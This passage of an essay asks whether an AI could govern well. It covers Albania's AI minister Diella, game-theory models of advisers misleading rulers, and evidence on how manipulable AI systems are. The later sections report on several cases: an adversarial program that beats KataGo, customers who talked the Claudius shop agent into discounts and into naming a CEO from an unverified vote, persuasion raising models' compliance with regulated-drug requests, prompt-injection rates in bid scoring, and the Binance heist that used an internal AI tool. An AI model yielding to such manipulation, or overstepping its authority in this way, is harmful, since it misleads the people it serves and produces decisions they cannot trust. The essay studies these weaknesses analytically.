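IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises findings by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors have charged the agency's director, its deputy director and two technology company owners. They accuse the officials of rigging tenders in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and cash.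 As of August 2026, the allegations had not led to any indictments, and the investigation was still under way.

The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders, and EFE found no sign that anyone had used Diella's platform to commit irregularities. Rama said "we have to wait and see" when asked about the case early in 2026, according to the Kosovo newspaper Koha. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be open to audit.

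Even so, the allegations describe kinds of corruption that an honest evaluator would not stop. If an official writes the requirements for a contract so that only one company can meet them, software that compares the bids fairly will choose that company every time, and its fairness will make the result look clean. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. If that happened, the bids would not have revealed it.

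Rama's remark about cousins therefore covers only part of the problem. The people who run Diella still have relatives, and they can change its instructions or the data it receives. An AI that scored bids without bias could remove some opportunities for corruption, such as bribing an evaluator to mark down a rival's bid. The benefit would depend on how much of Albania's corruption happens at the scoring stage, and the AKSHI case suggests that a lot of it may happen elsewhere.

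### The actor's lawsuit

Bisha learned of the appointment by watching the cabinet presentation. According to her court filing, she had signed a contract in December 2024 that allowed the use of her face and voice for the e-Albania assistant for one year. She says nobody told her the avatar would become a minister. She sued Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and the private company that helped produce the avatar, seeking €1 million in damages and an order to suspend the use of her likeness until the court ruled.

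The government replied that the claim had no basis and that the court would decide. Elton Peppo, a law professor at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that the case mainly concerns personal data, which under Albanian law can be used only for the agreed purpose and period.

The lawsuit provides little evidence about whether an AI can govern, but it involves the difference between advice and authority. A portal assistant explains how to get a certificate, while a minister speaks for the state. Bisha said she worried about what her double would say in parliament, where other people controlled its words.

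### A smaller job than the one announced

On October 31, 2026, Rama presented Diella 4.0, whose new features were for the portal. Users can now ask for a service aloud instead of searching through menus. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *阿爾巴尼亞AI助理升級 民眾語音申辦服務更輕鬆*, gives the example of a pension certificate. Diella asks whether the person needs it for use in Albania or abroad, fills in the form from data the state already holds, requests anything missing and produces the document. Pensioners can start 19 services this way. The work is clerical, though it looks like a real improvement for people who struggle with websites.

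On November 17, the government launched a new centralised procurement system. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and that Diella will manage a virtual file on each business so bidders no longer have to collect paperwork. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the official account of the launch, states that technology will support every stage but humans will still make the decisions.

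The present role counts as advice on the four-degree scale, whereas the original announcement suggested at least a reviewed decision, and possibly a binding one. The government always planned to transfer responsibilities gradually, so the present role could be a first stage. Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which will work on a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as expecting the two together to have "much greater control over the process", which is in tension with the assurance that people will decide.

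Rama added that losing bidders would be able to check every page by hand, and that the process would not be "closed off on Diella's screen", contrary to what was first said. This is a sensible safeguard if somebody has the time and knowledge to do the checking.

### A cabinet adviser, a director and a party leader

Other institutions have given AI systems positions with less publicity, or tried to. The table compares them with Diella.

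| System | Who gave it the position | Degree of rule | Who could overrule it | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diella, Albania | The prime minister, under a presidential decree | Advice, in the procurement role planned for it | The prime minister and procurement officials | Works as a portal assistant; procurement role in preparation in November 2026 |
| National AI System, United Arab Emirates | The prime minister | Advice | The cabinet, by ignoring it | Announced in June 2025, with a seat from January 2026 |
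| SKAI, Kazakhstan | The state-owned fund Samruk-Kazyna | One vote in a binding decision | The other directors, by outvoting it, and the government as owner | Joined the board in October 2025 |
| AI leader of Path to Rebirth, Japan | The party | None over the public | The party's human members | Announced in September 2025, with a human as formal leader |
| AI candidates in Japan, Britain and the United States | The people who ran on their behalf | None | The voters, and the human candidates | All lost |

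The systems that received an office were given it by someone who already had authority, and none of the systems got its position by showing that it governed better than people. Their titles are also a poor guide to what they decide. SKAI, a director, has more formal say over decisions than Diella, a minister.

The Emirati system has the most modest title. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that it would be an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. It would analyse decisions as they are made and give technical advice. Ministers can disregard this advice, so it is counsel in Hobbes's sense. The system's influence could still be large because it would advise so many bodies, and a single mistake could affect all of them at once.

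Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that holds the Kazakh state's stakes in major companies, including its oil, uranium and railway businesses, announced that its AI system, SKAI, would have a full vote on its board. According to the fund, SKAI learned from internal documents and from board decisions going back to 2008. The chair has to count a vote, unlike advice, but one vote rarely changes the outcome. If nine directors vote and a simple majority decides, SKAI changes the result only when the other eight split four against four, which almost never happens on boards that usually agree. SKAI might have more influence through the analysis it gives the other directors before they vote, as any good adviser could. Because it learned from the board's past decisions, it may also tend to repeat the board's habits, including bad ones.

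The Japanese party that chose an AI as its leader had very little power to give it. Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor who came second in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, founded Path to Rebirth in January 2025. The party won no seats in that summer's elections for the Tokyo assembly and the upper house of parliament. Ishimaru stepped down, and the party announced that an AI would lead it. Koki Okumura, a doctoral student who had won the contest to succeed Ishimaru, became the formal leader and described himself as the AI's assistant. The role he described for the AI was closer to administration than to leadership. He said it would not dictate members' political activities and would deal with matters such as how to share out the party's resources.

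### Candidates who promised to obey

People have tried to get AI systems elected by voters rather than appointed by a ruler. In each of the best-known cases, the legal candidate was a human.

In 2018, Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, on a promise to let AI shape policy, and came third with about 4,000 votes. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". Residents could talk at any hour to an AI version of him, which collected and organised their opinions. A panel of local people would then vote on the resulting policies, and Endacott would follow the panel in parliament if elected. He received 179 votes.

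Victor Miller, who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in the same year, proposed something much closer to AI rule. He promised that VIC, a chatbot he had built on OpenAI's technology, would make all the decisions, while he would attend the meetings and sign the papers. He said he got the idea after the city refused his request for public records. An AI, he argued, would have known the law. This was again an argument for an AI's reliability rather than its brilliance. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified voter can hold the office, but the ballot carried Miller's own name, and he stayed in the race. He won 327 votes, about 3 percent.

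Miller's promise resembles the covenant that, for Hobbes, turns counsel into command, but VIC could not have held him to it. If Miller had won and disliked one of its decisions, he could have ignored it, reworded the question until he got a different answer, or switched to another model. Voters who wanted to be governed by VIC would therefore have had to trust Miller to keep his promise.

They would also have had to trust OpenAI. During the campaign, the company shut down Miller's chatbot for breaking its rules on political campaigning, and he had to rebuild it. A mayor who depended on OpenAI's model would have needed the company's permission to keep working, though no voter or court had given it any say in who governed Cheyenne. Diella also runs on technology from outside Albania, so its suppliers could shut down a government minister.

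## Does greater intelligence protect a ruler from being misled?

Rama's case for Diella was that nobody could bribe it. But even a ruler who takes no bribes depends on counsellors who, as Hobbes warned, have their own interests. A general may overstate a threat to get a larger army, or a governor may hide a famine to keep his post. A sufficiently intelligent ruler might see through such deceptions.

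### Flattery and fear

Niccolò Machiavelli thought a wise ruler was harder to mislead. In chapter 23 of *The Prince*, written around 1513, he warned that courts are full of flatterers, who succeed because people are too pleased with themselves to judge their own affairs well. A prince can protect himself only by showing that the truth does not offend him, but if everyone may tell him the truth, he loses their respect. Machiavelli therefore advised choosing a few wise men and letting only them speak frankly. He added that this would not work for a prince who lacked wisdom himself. Such a prince could not see through his counsellors, who would each pursue their own interests unless forced to be honest.

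An AI ruler might not have the vanity that flatterers exploit, although only experiments can show whether real systems resist flattery. Fear causes a different problem, which does not depend on any weakness in the ruler. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described it in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his 1998 book on dictatorship. The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say what they think, so a powerful ruler knows little about how much support he has. Wintrobe's example is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing and often entered musical contests. Because Nero could command applause, he could not find out whether anyone liked the music.

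*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) opens with the case of the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu. In December 1989, he stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest to address a crowd that party officials had assembled. Film of the event shows his shock when the crowd jeered, and he was dead within four days.

In one mathematical model, the ruler makes no mistakes in reasoning. Suppose he has a 40 percent chance of being popular. The public cheers if he is popular, but may also cheer out of fear if he is not, and this becomes more likely as the regime becomes more repressive. In a mild regime, where an unpopular ruler gets cheers only 10 percent of the time, hearing them raises the chance that he is popular to 87 percent. In a harsh regime, where an unpopular ruler gets them 80 percent of the time, the chance rises only to 45 percent. A more intelligent ruler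 could not learn any more from the same cheers.

The ruler must then choose between mobilising his security forces, which is costly and may be unnecessary, and doing nothing, which may lose him his position. Gehlbach and colleagues find that this dilemma disappears in the mildest regimes, because the opposition also believes the cheers and does not revolt. In harsher regimes, partly rigged elections can help. Suppose the opposition revolts whenever it sees more than a 30 percent chance that the ruler is unpopular. In the harsh regime above, the best-designed election raises his chance of surviving without mobilising from 45 to 65 percent, by persuading his opponents, who don't know how popular he is either, not to revolt. If he loses the election, he learns the truth too late to mobilise.

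An AI that punished its critics would face the same problem. It could learn more by making criticism safe, which depends on how it treats people rather than how well it reasons.

### A biased adviser and a perfect reasoner

A ruler can also stay ignorant when nobody is afraid. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an adviser who can speak freely but whose goals differ slightly from the ruler's.

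Suppose that a queen has to set the army's budget on a scale from 0 to 1. The right budget, θ, depends on a threat that only her general understands, and she considers every value equally likely. He wants the budget to be higher than the right one by an amount b, his bias, which she knows. If she chooses a budget a, their losses are:

$$\text{queen: } (a-\theta)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{general: } (a-\theta-b)^2$$

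The general can say anything at no cost, and the queen cannot check it.

The general cannot credibly report an exact figure. Suppose the right budget is 0.40 and his bias makes him want 0.05 more. If the queen took his reports literally, he would report 0.45. Knowing this, she would subtract 0.05, so he would add 0.10, and so on. A vague report can still be credible. If the general may only call the threat low, medium or high, he may not want to exaggerate, because moving up a whole category would produce a larger budget than he wants.

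Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a game theory course at MIT, works out where the categories must lie:

1. When the queen hears that the right budget lies in some interval, she chooses the midpoint.
2. At the border between two intervals, the general has to be equally happy with either midpoint. Otherwise, he would misreport budgets close to the border. The budget he wants there, which is the border plus b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints.
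3. This is true only if each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b.

With N intervals, these extra lengths add up to 2N(N−1)b. The whole scale has length 1, and the first interval needs some length of its own, so the general can convey at most N intervals, where N is the largest whole number that satisfies

$$2N(N-1)b < 1$$

With a bias of 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so three fit but four do not. Dividing the remaining 0.4 equally among the three intervals makes them about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 long. The cuts are therefore near 0.133 and 0.467, and the queen sets a budget of about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. With a bias of 0.25 or more, not even two intervals fit, so the general conveys nothing and she sets the budget at 0.5 whatever he tells her. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof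 that such intervals exist, so the result stands.

The queen already reasons perfectly. She knows what the general wants, draws the correct conclusion from every report, and has no inconsistent preferences that anyone could exploit. She lacks information but is never deceived, and a more intelligent queen would be in the same position. The general is worse off too, because he would rather have a reputation for exact honesty than face her justified distrust.

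A credulous queen would do better than the perfect reasoner. If she believed every word, the general would report 0.05 too much each time, and her average loss would be 0.0025. The perfect reasoner's is about 0.016, more than six times as large. Believing the general remains the better policy until his bias reaches about 0.29, after which she would do better to ignore him.

### Giving up the decision

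An intelligent queen could deliberately get the benefits of credulity by letting the general set the budget. In the best version of this arrangement, given in Wolitzky's notes, the general may choose any budget up to 1 − b, where b is his bias and is below one half. With a bias of 0.25, which makes talking to him useless, a ceiling of 0.75 halves the queen's average loss, from 0.083 to 0.042.

However, the queen has to keep her promise. Once the general chooses a figure, she can often work out the right budget from it, and she will be tempted to overrule him. If he expects that, his choice is just another report, and the advantage disappears. So she needs self-restraint more than insight. She also gives up some authority, because the general's decision is binding below the ceiling.

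Improving the conversation itself helps much less. When the bias is 0.1, the general reveals only whether the right budget is above 0.3 in the best ordinary report. In a method Wolitzky describes, he first reveals whether it is above 0.2. If it is, a lottery that neither side can rig gives him a five-in-nine chance to reveal whether it is also above 0.4. The risk of getting stuck with a vague answer discourages him from exaggerating at the start. But the queen's average loss falls only from 0.0308 to 0.0300, about 3 percent.

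Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) found in *Noisy talk* that randomly garbling some messages can also make an adviser more informative. With the right amount of noise, this works as well as any system for passing messages between adviser and ruler, including one with a trusted go-between. But at a bias of 0.1, no such system beats the two-stage conversation, so even a superintelligent designer could gain at most 3 percent this way.

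### Two advisers with different interests

The queen can do much better with a second adviser. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that when a decision involves more than one issue, two advisers can together reveal everything, however biased they are.

Suppose the queen sets the budgets for the army and the schools. The general wants too much for the army but agrees with her about schools, while the education minister wants too much for schools but agrees with her about the army. She should believe the general about schools and the minister about the army. Neither can gain by lying, because each influences only the budget they agree with her about. The method also works when the general wants more for the army and less for schools, because there is still some combination of the two budgets on which he has no reason to lie, and the queen asks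 him only about that. It fails if the two advisers' biases fall along the same line, for example if one wants exactly the reverse of what the other wants.

Battaglini's 1999 draft gives the example of the US House of Representatives' 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act. The car industry talked about unemployment, and environmentalists talked about health. Each side nearly ignored the other's subject, but Congress learned a good deal from the two together.

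Intelligence is useful here because the ruler has to know what each adviser wants. A ruler who could work this out from years of past advice would know whom to believe about what. But the method has limits that have little to do with the ruler's ability:

- Both advisers must know the whole situation. In practice, an education minister may know very little about tanks, and the general who does is the one with a reason to exaggerate.
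- With only one issue, the advisers can check each other, but not reliably. The queen could threaten to choose something they both hate whenever their reports differ, but then an honest mistake would trigger the punishment.
- A fixed total budget can cause trouble. According to a result by Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi that Wolitzky summarises, full honesty generally breaks down when the set of possible policies is limited in this way. The general may understate what schools need in order to leave more room for the army.
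- The advisers may make a deal. Under Battaglini's assumptions, an informal agreement to lie falls apart, because each adviser does better by breaking it. A bribe or a threat could hold it together.

### Evidence that the ruler can check

Crawford and Sobel's general makes claims that nobody can verify. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with a second group of models, in which the information is verifiable, so advisers can withhold evidence but cannot lie. If a ministry had inspection reports showing that its schools were safe, it would produce them, so a ruler should suspect a ministry that produces nothing. A sharp ruler has an advantage here because a dull one may not notice that anything is missing, but even a sharp ruler has to know that the inspections took place.

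Audits also work better for a more capable ruler. Suppose an official gains 100 from a false report and pays a fine of 1,000 if an auditor catches it. If every audit of a false report exposes the lie, auditing slightly more than 10 percent of reports makes lying unprofitable. If an audit exposes the lie only half the time, the ruler has to audit more than 20 percent.

An AI could also compare far more records than a human official can. A governor who invented a good harvest would also have to falsify grain prices, rail freight records and the mills' accounts. This protects the ruler only if different people keep those records, since a single office that controlled all of them could easily make them agree. The governor might have an AI too, and then the ruler's advantage over the governor would matter more than how capable either was.

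Even a rough independent estimate can be worth more than the adviser's report. Suppose the queen's spies narrow the right budget down to a range 0.2 wide. A general with a bias of 0.05 can now tell her nothing more, because his bias is a quarter of the remaining range. But her average loss still falls to about 0.003, from 0.016 when she relied on him alone.

Greater intelligence best protects a ruler against lies that conflict with evidence from other sources and omissions that a careful reader would notice. It helps much less when one person controls all the evidence, or when the relevant fact exists only in someone's mind.

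### Dishonest ballots

An AI that tried to govern according to citizens' wishes would have to ask them what they want, and they might not answer honestly.

*Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2024) sets out the main result, which Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved independently. It applies to any rule that picks a single winner from voters' rankings of three or more options, provided each option wins under some set of rankings. Unless the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter's favourite always wins, some voter can sometimes get a better result by lying about their ranking.

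The Borda count is an example. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. Suppose ties go to the alphabetically first option. Three voters rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A.

| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| One of the three reports A, C, B | 6 | 6 | 3 | A, on the tie-break |
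| All three report A, C, B, and the other two report C, B, A | 6 | 2 | 7 | C |

In the second row, a voter who prefers A makes A win by pretending to like B least. This tactic is dangerous because if all three voters who prefer A try it and the other two expect it, C wins, as in the last row, which is the worst result for the three.

The theorem applies however intelligent the vote counter is, because it covers every such rule, including rules that only a superintelligence could devise. An AI might try to guess which ballots were dishonest and correct them, but the correction would be part of the rule, and voters could adapt their lies to it. Splitting the choice into a series of yes-or-no votes does not help either, because the series as a whole still picks one of three options.

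The theorem leaves some ways to avoid manipulation. People have no reason to lie in a simple majority vote between two options, or when one ballot is drawn at random and followed, although the random draw could impose a policy that almost everyone opposes. An AI could also infer what people want from what they buy or where they move, but once they knew it was watching, they would have a reason to change their behaviour.

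In practice, this kind of manipulation may be fairly mild. According to the theorem, it is possible in some situations, but these need not be common. A dishonest voter also has to predict how others will vote, and in a large country one ballot rarely changes the result. An organised group with good polling would be a more serious threat.

### One ruler or many institutions

In his 2024 book *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that even wise and good people make bad decisions when they get bad information. He also considers how many decision-makers a manipulator has to mislead. In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that an AI could take over a dictatorship by manipulating "just a single paranoid individual". In the United States, an AI that learned to manipulate the president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state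 governors and the media.

Harari notes that Roman emperors had more to fear from subordinates than from popular revolutions. After the emperor Tiberius moved to Capri in AD 26, he depended heavily on Sejanus, the commander of his guard, for news from Rome. According to the ancient historian Josephus, Tiberius learned that Sejanus was plotting against him only when his sister-in-law Antonia wrote to him. Although Tiberius was an experienced ruler, he needed a source of information that Sejanus did not control to discover the plot.

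Harari worries about AI systems that manipulate human rulers, but his argument also applies to humans who manipulate an AI ruler. Five ordinary institutions can be harder to mislead than one very clever ruler. Suppose a deceiver has a 10 percent chance of fooling the ruler and a 50 percent chance of fooling each institution. If the institutions judge independently and all five have to agree, the deceiver's chance of fooling them all is only about 3 percent.

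This advantage depends on where the five institutions get their information and how they make decisions. If they rely on the same briefing or the same AI model, one lie may fool them all. If a decision needs only three of the five to agree, the deceiver's chance of success rises to 50 percent. If any one institution can veto a decision, a deceiver who wants to block it has a 97 percent chance of fooling at least one.

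## How easily are today's capable AI systems manipulated?

Crawford and Sobel's queen reasons perfectly and lacks only information. Real AI systems also make mistakes about things they can see, and a manipulator can search for those mistakes. The clearest example is a program for the board game Go that played far better than any human but had a weakness that much worse players could exploit.

### The weak program that beat KataGo

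Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Both see the whole board, so neither can lie about the position. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than the best professionals.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo. Its training took less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

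Most amateurs lose to KataGo at Go but can beat the attacking program. The program beats KataGo by steering the game into an unusual kind of position that KataGo misjudges, and then capturing a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. Human experts studied the games, learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman Go programs.

KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move, and searching more only somewhat reduced its losses to the attacker. When it examined about 4,000 positions per move, which already made it much stronger than any human, the attacker won 96 percent of games. When a nearly identical version examined ten million, the attacker still won 72 percent.

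Repairs have also had limited success. Wang and colleagues' first attack made KataGo end the game too early when it played without searching ahead. They blocked it with a fixed rule and trained a new attacker, which found the ring weakness. Versions of KataGo that had practised against the ring attack still had the underlying weakness. In a 2024 follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, two years after the ring weakness was discovered, some of the same researchers tested three repairs: training on positions built to show the known attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different neural network design. Some of these stopped the old attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

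KataGo's record in ordinary games did not reveal the problem. A government that judged an AI official by its average performance could miss a similar weakness, because the cases that expose it may not arise until someone looks for them.

Some differences between Go and government could make a governing AI harder to manipulate than KataGo, and others could make it easier. The attacker needed a copy of KataGo to practise on, and a lobbyist may not have a copy of the governing AI. On the other hand, Go has fixed rules and open information, and KataGo trained entirely on games against an opponent trying to win. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

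### A shopkeeper eager to please

Training a program to beat KataGo takes expertise. Customers of an AI shopkeeper got what they wanted just by chatting with it.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in spring 2025 in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system, while people from Andon Labs filled the fridge. It was told to make a profit and not go bankrupt.

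The customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. It was much weaker at protecting its money, and the shop ran at a loss. Customers talked it into numerous discount codes, then used those codes to persuade it to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some goods away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25 percent staff discount when 99 percent of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and said it would drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

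Some of the losses had nothing to do with manipulation. Claudius told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and it ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Better tools could fix mistakes like these without making Claudius harder to fool.

The second phase tested this imperfectly. Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, let Claudius see what it had paid for each item, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic did not add new defences against manipulation. According to Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (December 2025), the shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic considered the compulsory checks among the most useful changes.

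Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, called Seymour Cash, partly to stop it from giving away so much. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, and the number of free items halved. But the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item. It denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency towards customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic attributes this to the manager running on the same underlying model as Claudius and sharing many of its blind spots.

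The incident most relevant to government was an election. Staff were voting on a name for the AI manager, and one of them claimed that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague named Mihir had suggested. Claudius accepted this without evidence. The same person then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused naming the manager with choosing one and announced that Mihir was now the chief executive. The experimenters had to take back control.

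Claudius could have prevented this without being any smarter. During the same phase, it had a tool for creating and reading online forms, which it could have used to collect the votes directly. In most countries, election officials likewise count ballots instead of trusting one person's account of how a district voted.

Part of the improvement may have come from customers making less effort to manipulate the AI. Anthropic noticed that its staff had grown tired of pressing for deals, so it let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try. They quickly got free goods and persuaded the AI to buy a PlayStation and a live fish, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). People trying to mislead a government usually have more at stake than customers seeking free snacks, and would not lose interest so soon.

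In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), an AI agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. When a reporter for NBC News (2026) asked for a discount on a candle, Luna refused. One refusal is weak evidence that Luna resists manipulation, since even Claudius turned down some requests. Fortune (2026) reported that by June, Andon Labs had AI agents running several shops and cafés, each with a lead agent supervising others that handled purchasing, customers and logistics.

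### Techniques that work on people

Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave in so easily because its training as a helpful assistant made it act like a friend who wants to be nice. A controlled experiment provides some evidence that models pick up human social habits.

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven standard principles of persuasion in 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The principles come from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was also one of the researchers. Each persuasive message had a control version that made the same request without the persuasion. The model was supposed to refuse the requests, one of which was to insult the user. It complied with that harmless request at the following rates.

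| Principle | What the user appealed to | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert's word | 32% | 72% |
| Commitment | The model's agreement to a smaller request | 19% | 100% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 28% | 50% |
| Reciprocity | A favour the user had done | 12% | 23% |
| Scarcity | A shortage of time | 13% | 85% |
| Social proof | What other models had done | 90% | 96% |
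| Unity | A feeling of being family | 2% | 47% |

Persuasion raised compliance from 33 to 72 percent across both kinds of request. A different wording of the same principle might have given a very different number, so the table does not rank the principles.

The insult also makes the experiment hard to interpret. A user who asks for an insult and says it is fine will probably not suffer from getting one, so the model arguably did no harm by agreeing. A government should worry that irrelevant facts changed the answer. An expert vouching for the user doesn't make the insult more acceptable, just as an applicant's compliments don't make a building safer.

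The researchers now call that study preliminary. The larger study that followed, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All 126,000 conversations concerned requests for help making regulated drugs or a regulated ingredient. Persuasion raised compliance from 35 to 51 percent. All seven principles had some effect on all three models, and 19 of the 21 effects were statistically significant.

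The researchers deliberately picked substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, because persuasion can't change an answer that is always the same. Their scale also counted partial answers. The starting rate of 35 percent therefore doesn't show how these models usually respond to dangerous requests. The 16-point increase is the informative figure, and it applies to borderline cases, which also take up much of officials' time. An example is a benefit claim that almost meets the conditions.

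Some of the models noticed the attempts to persuade them, and one wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up". Meincke and colleagues compare this to people, who resist persuasion better once they recognise it, after which persuaders become more subtle. They suspect that models are susceptible to persuasion partly because they learn from text in which people defer to experts and return favours, and partly because human raters reward polite, cooperative answers during training. If so, a model could become much better at mathematics without becoming harder to persuade.

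### The tool inside Binance

Someone who can give an AI system orders in another person's name does not need to persuade it. This may be what happened in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) reconstructs the preparations from Binance's report. In June, an engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed software the attackers had tampered with. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned his role and his colleagues' names. In September, they drew a second engineer into a fake recruitment process, with interviews by people posing as a personnel officer and a chief executive, and got him to run malicious code on a company computer. On October 20, they used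 that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two more engineers' machines. Nine days later, they used those machines to reach the service that authorises payments. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* notes that Binance did not say what the AI tool was or how the attackers used it. The attackers may have deceived the tool, or it may have worked as intended for someone who appeared to be an authorised employee. In the second case, a more intelligent tool would have helped only if it could distinguish an attacker from a real employee.

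Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element in the hack was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. None of the other steps needed an AI model, and one of them exploited a permission that was too broad. That suggests a fairly ordinary defence, which is to limit what any one account may ask an AI tool to do and to require a second person's approval for anything expensive. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls.

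The same risk would apply to an AI minister such as Diella if it ever got the power to award contracts. Someone who took over an authorised official's account could influence the awards without offering the minister a bribe.

### Does resistance rise with capability?

The effect of persuasion fell from 39 percentage points in the 2025 study to 16 in the 2026 study. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, presents this as good news, but the drop doesn't cleanly measure progress in resisting manipulation, because the later study used different requests as well as different models. The improvement at Anthropic's shop is also hard to interpret, because the model, the tools, the instructions and the customers' enthusiasm all changed.

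Tests of prompt injection allow a fairer comparison, because different models can face the same attacks. In prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in text such as an email or web page to take control of an AI agent that reads it. In public procurement, for example, a bidder could hide a line in its offer telling the AI to give that offer the highest score.

In November 2025, Anthropic published results from one such test alongside Claude Opus 4.5. A single attempt succeeded against the model about one time in twenty. When the attacker could try ten times, at least one attempt succeeded in about a third of cases. Single attempts succeeded more than twice as often against OpenAI's and Google's leading models of the same month. The three models were close rivals in general ability, so the gap probably has more to do with how much effort each company put into this defence. These results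 are a year old, and the rates for current models will be different.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured the attacker's effort instead. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared two models released six months apart. Expert testers needed about ten minutes to find a general way around the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. This is a large improvement, but the institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. Such misuse differs from manipulating an AI ruler, because the user wants forbidden help and isn't trying to change a decision about somebody else. The figures are still useful because they show how much effort an attack can take. Seven hours of expert work would deter a casual attacker, but hardly anyone who hoped to win a €40 million contract.

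The example of KataGo suggests that a system can be highly skilled and still have almost no resistance to manipulation. Language models may resist better because they can recognise a trick from a description of it, and the models that noticed the flattery did something like this. Capability probably helps a system resist manipulation much more when its developers train it to use that capability for this purpose than when they don't.

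A model that is harder to manipulate can still cause more damage. If a new model is half as likely as the old one to fall for a trick, and a government therefore lets it approve payments ten times as large, the expected loss from each attempt is five times as high. This could easily happen, because more capable systems tend to get more access. Attackers can also use AI to write and test far more attempts than they could by hand.

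### How an AI ruler's weaknesses differ from a human's

Someone with access to a copy of an AI ruler can practise deceiving it in private and start afresh after every failure, whereas a courtier caught lying to a king will face suspicion the next time and may be executed. Even a trick that works only once in a hundred tries has a 95 percent chance of working at least once in 300. A government can make this harder by keeping its model secret and limiting how often anyone may query it. That is only a partial defence, since the ring attack also beat Go programs that the attacker had never practised against.

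Copies of one model tend to fall for the same lies, so a successful trick is also more useful. If a country puts the same model in office in each of 100 districts, a cheat needs only one trick, whereas someone bribing 100 human officials has to find out what each one wants, and any of them might report him. Giving the districts different models would help, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, and all three models in the 2026 persuasion study responded to the same appeals.

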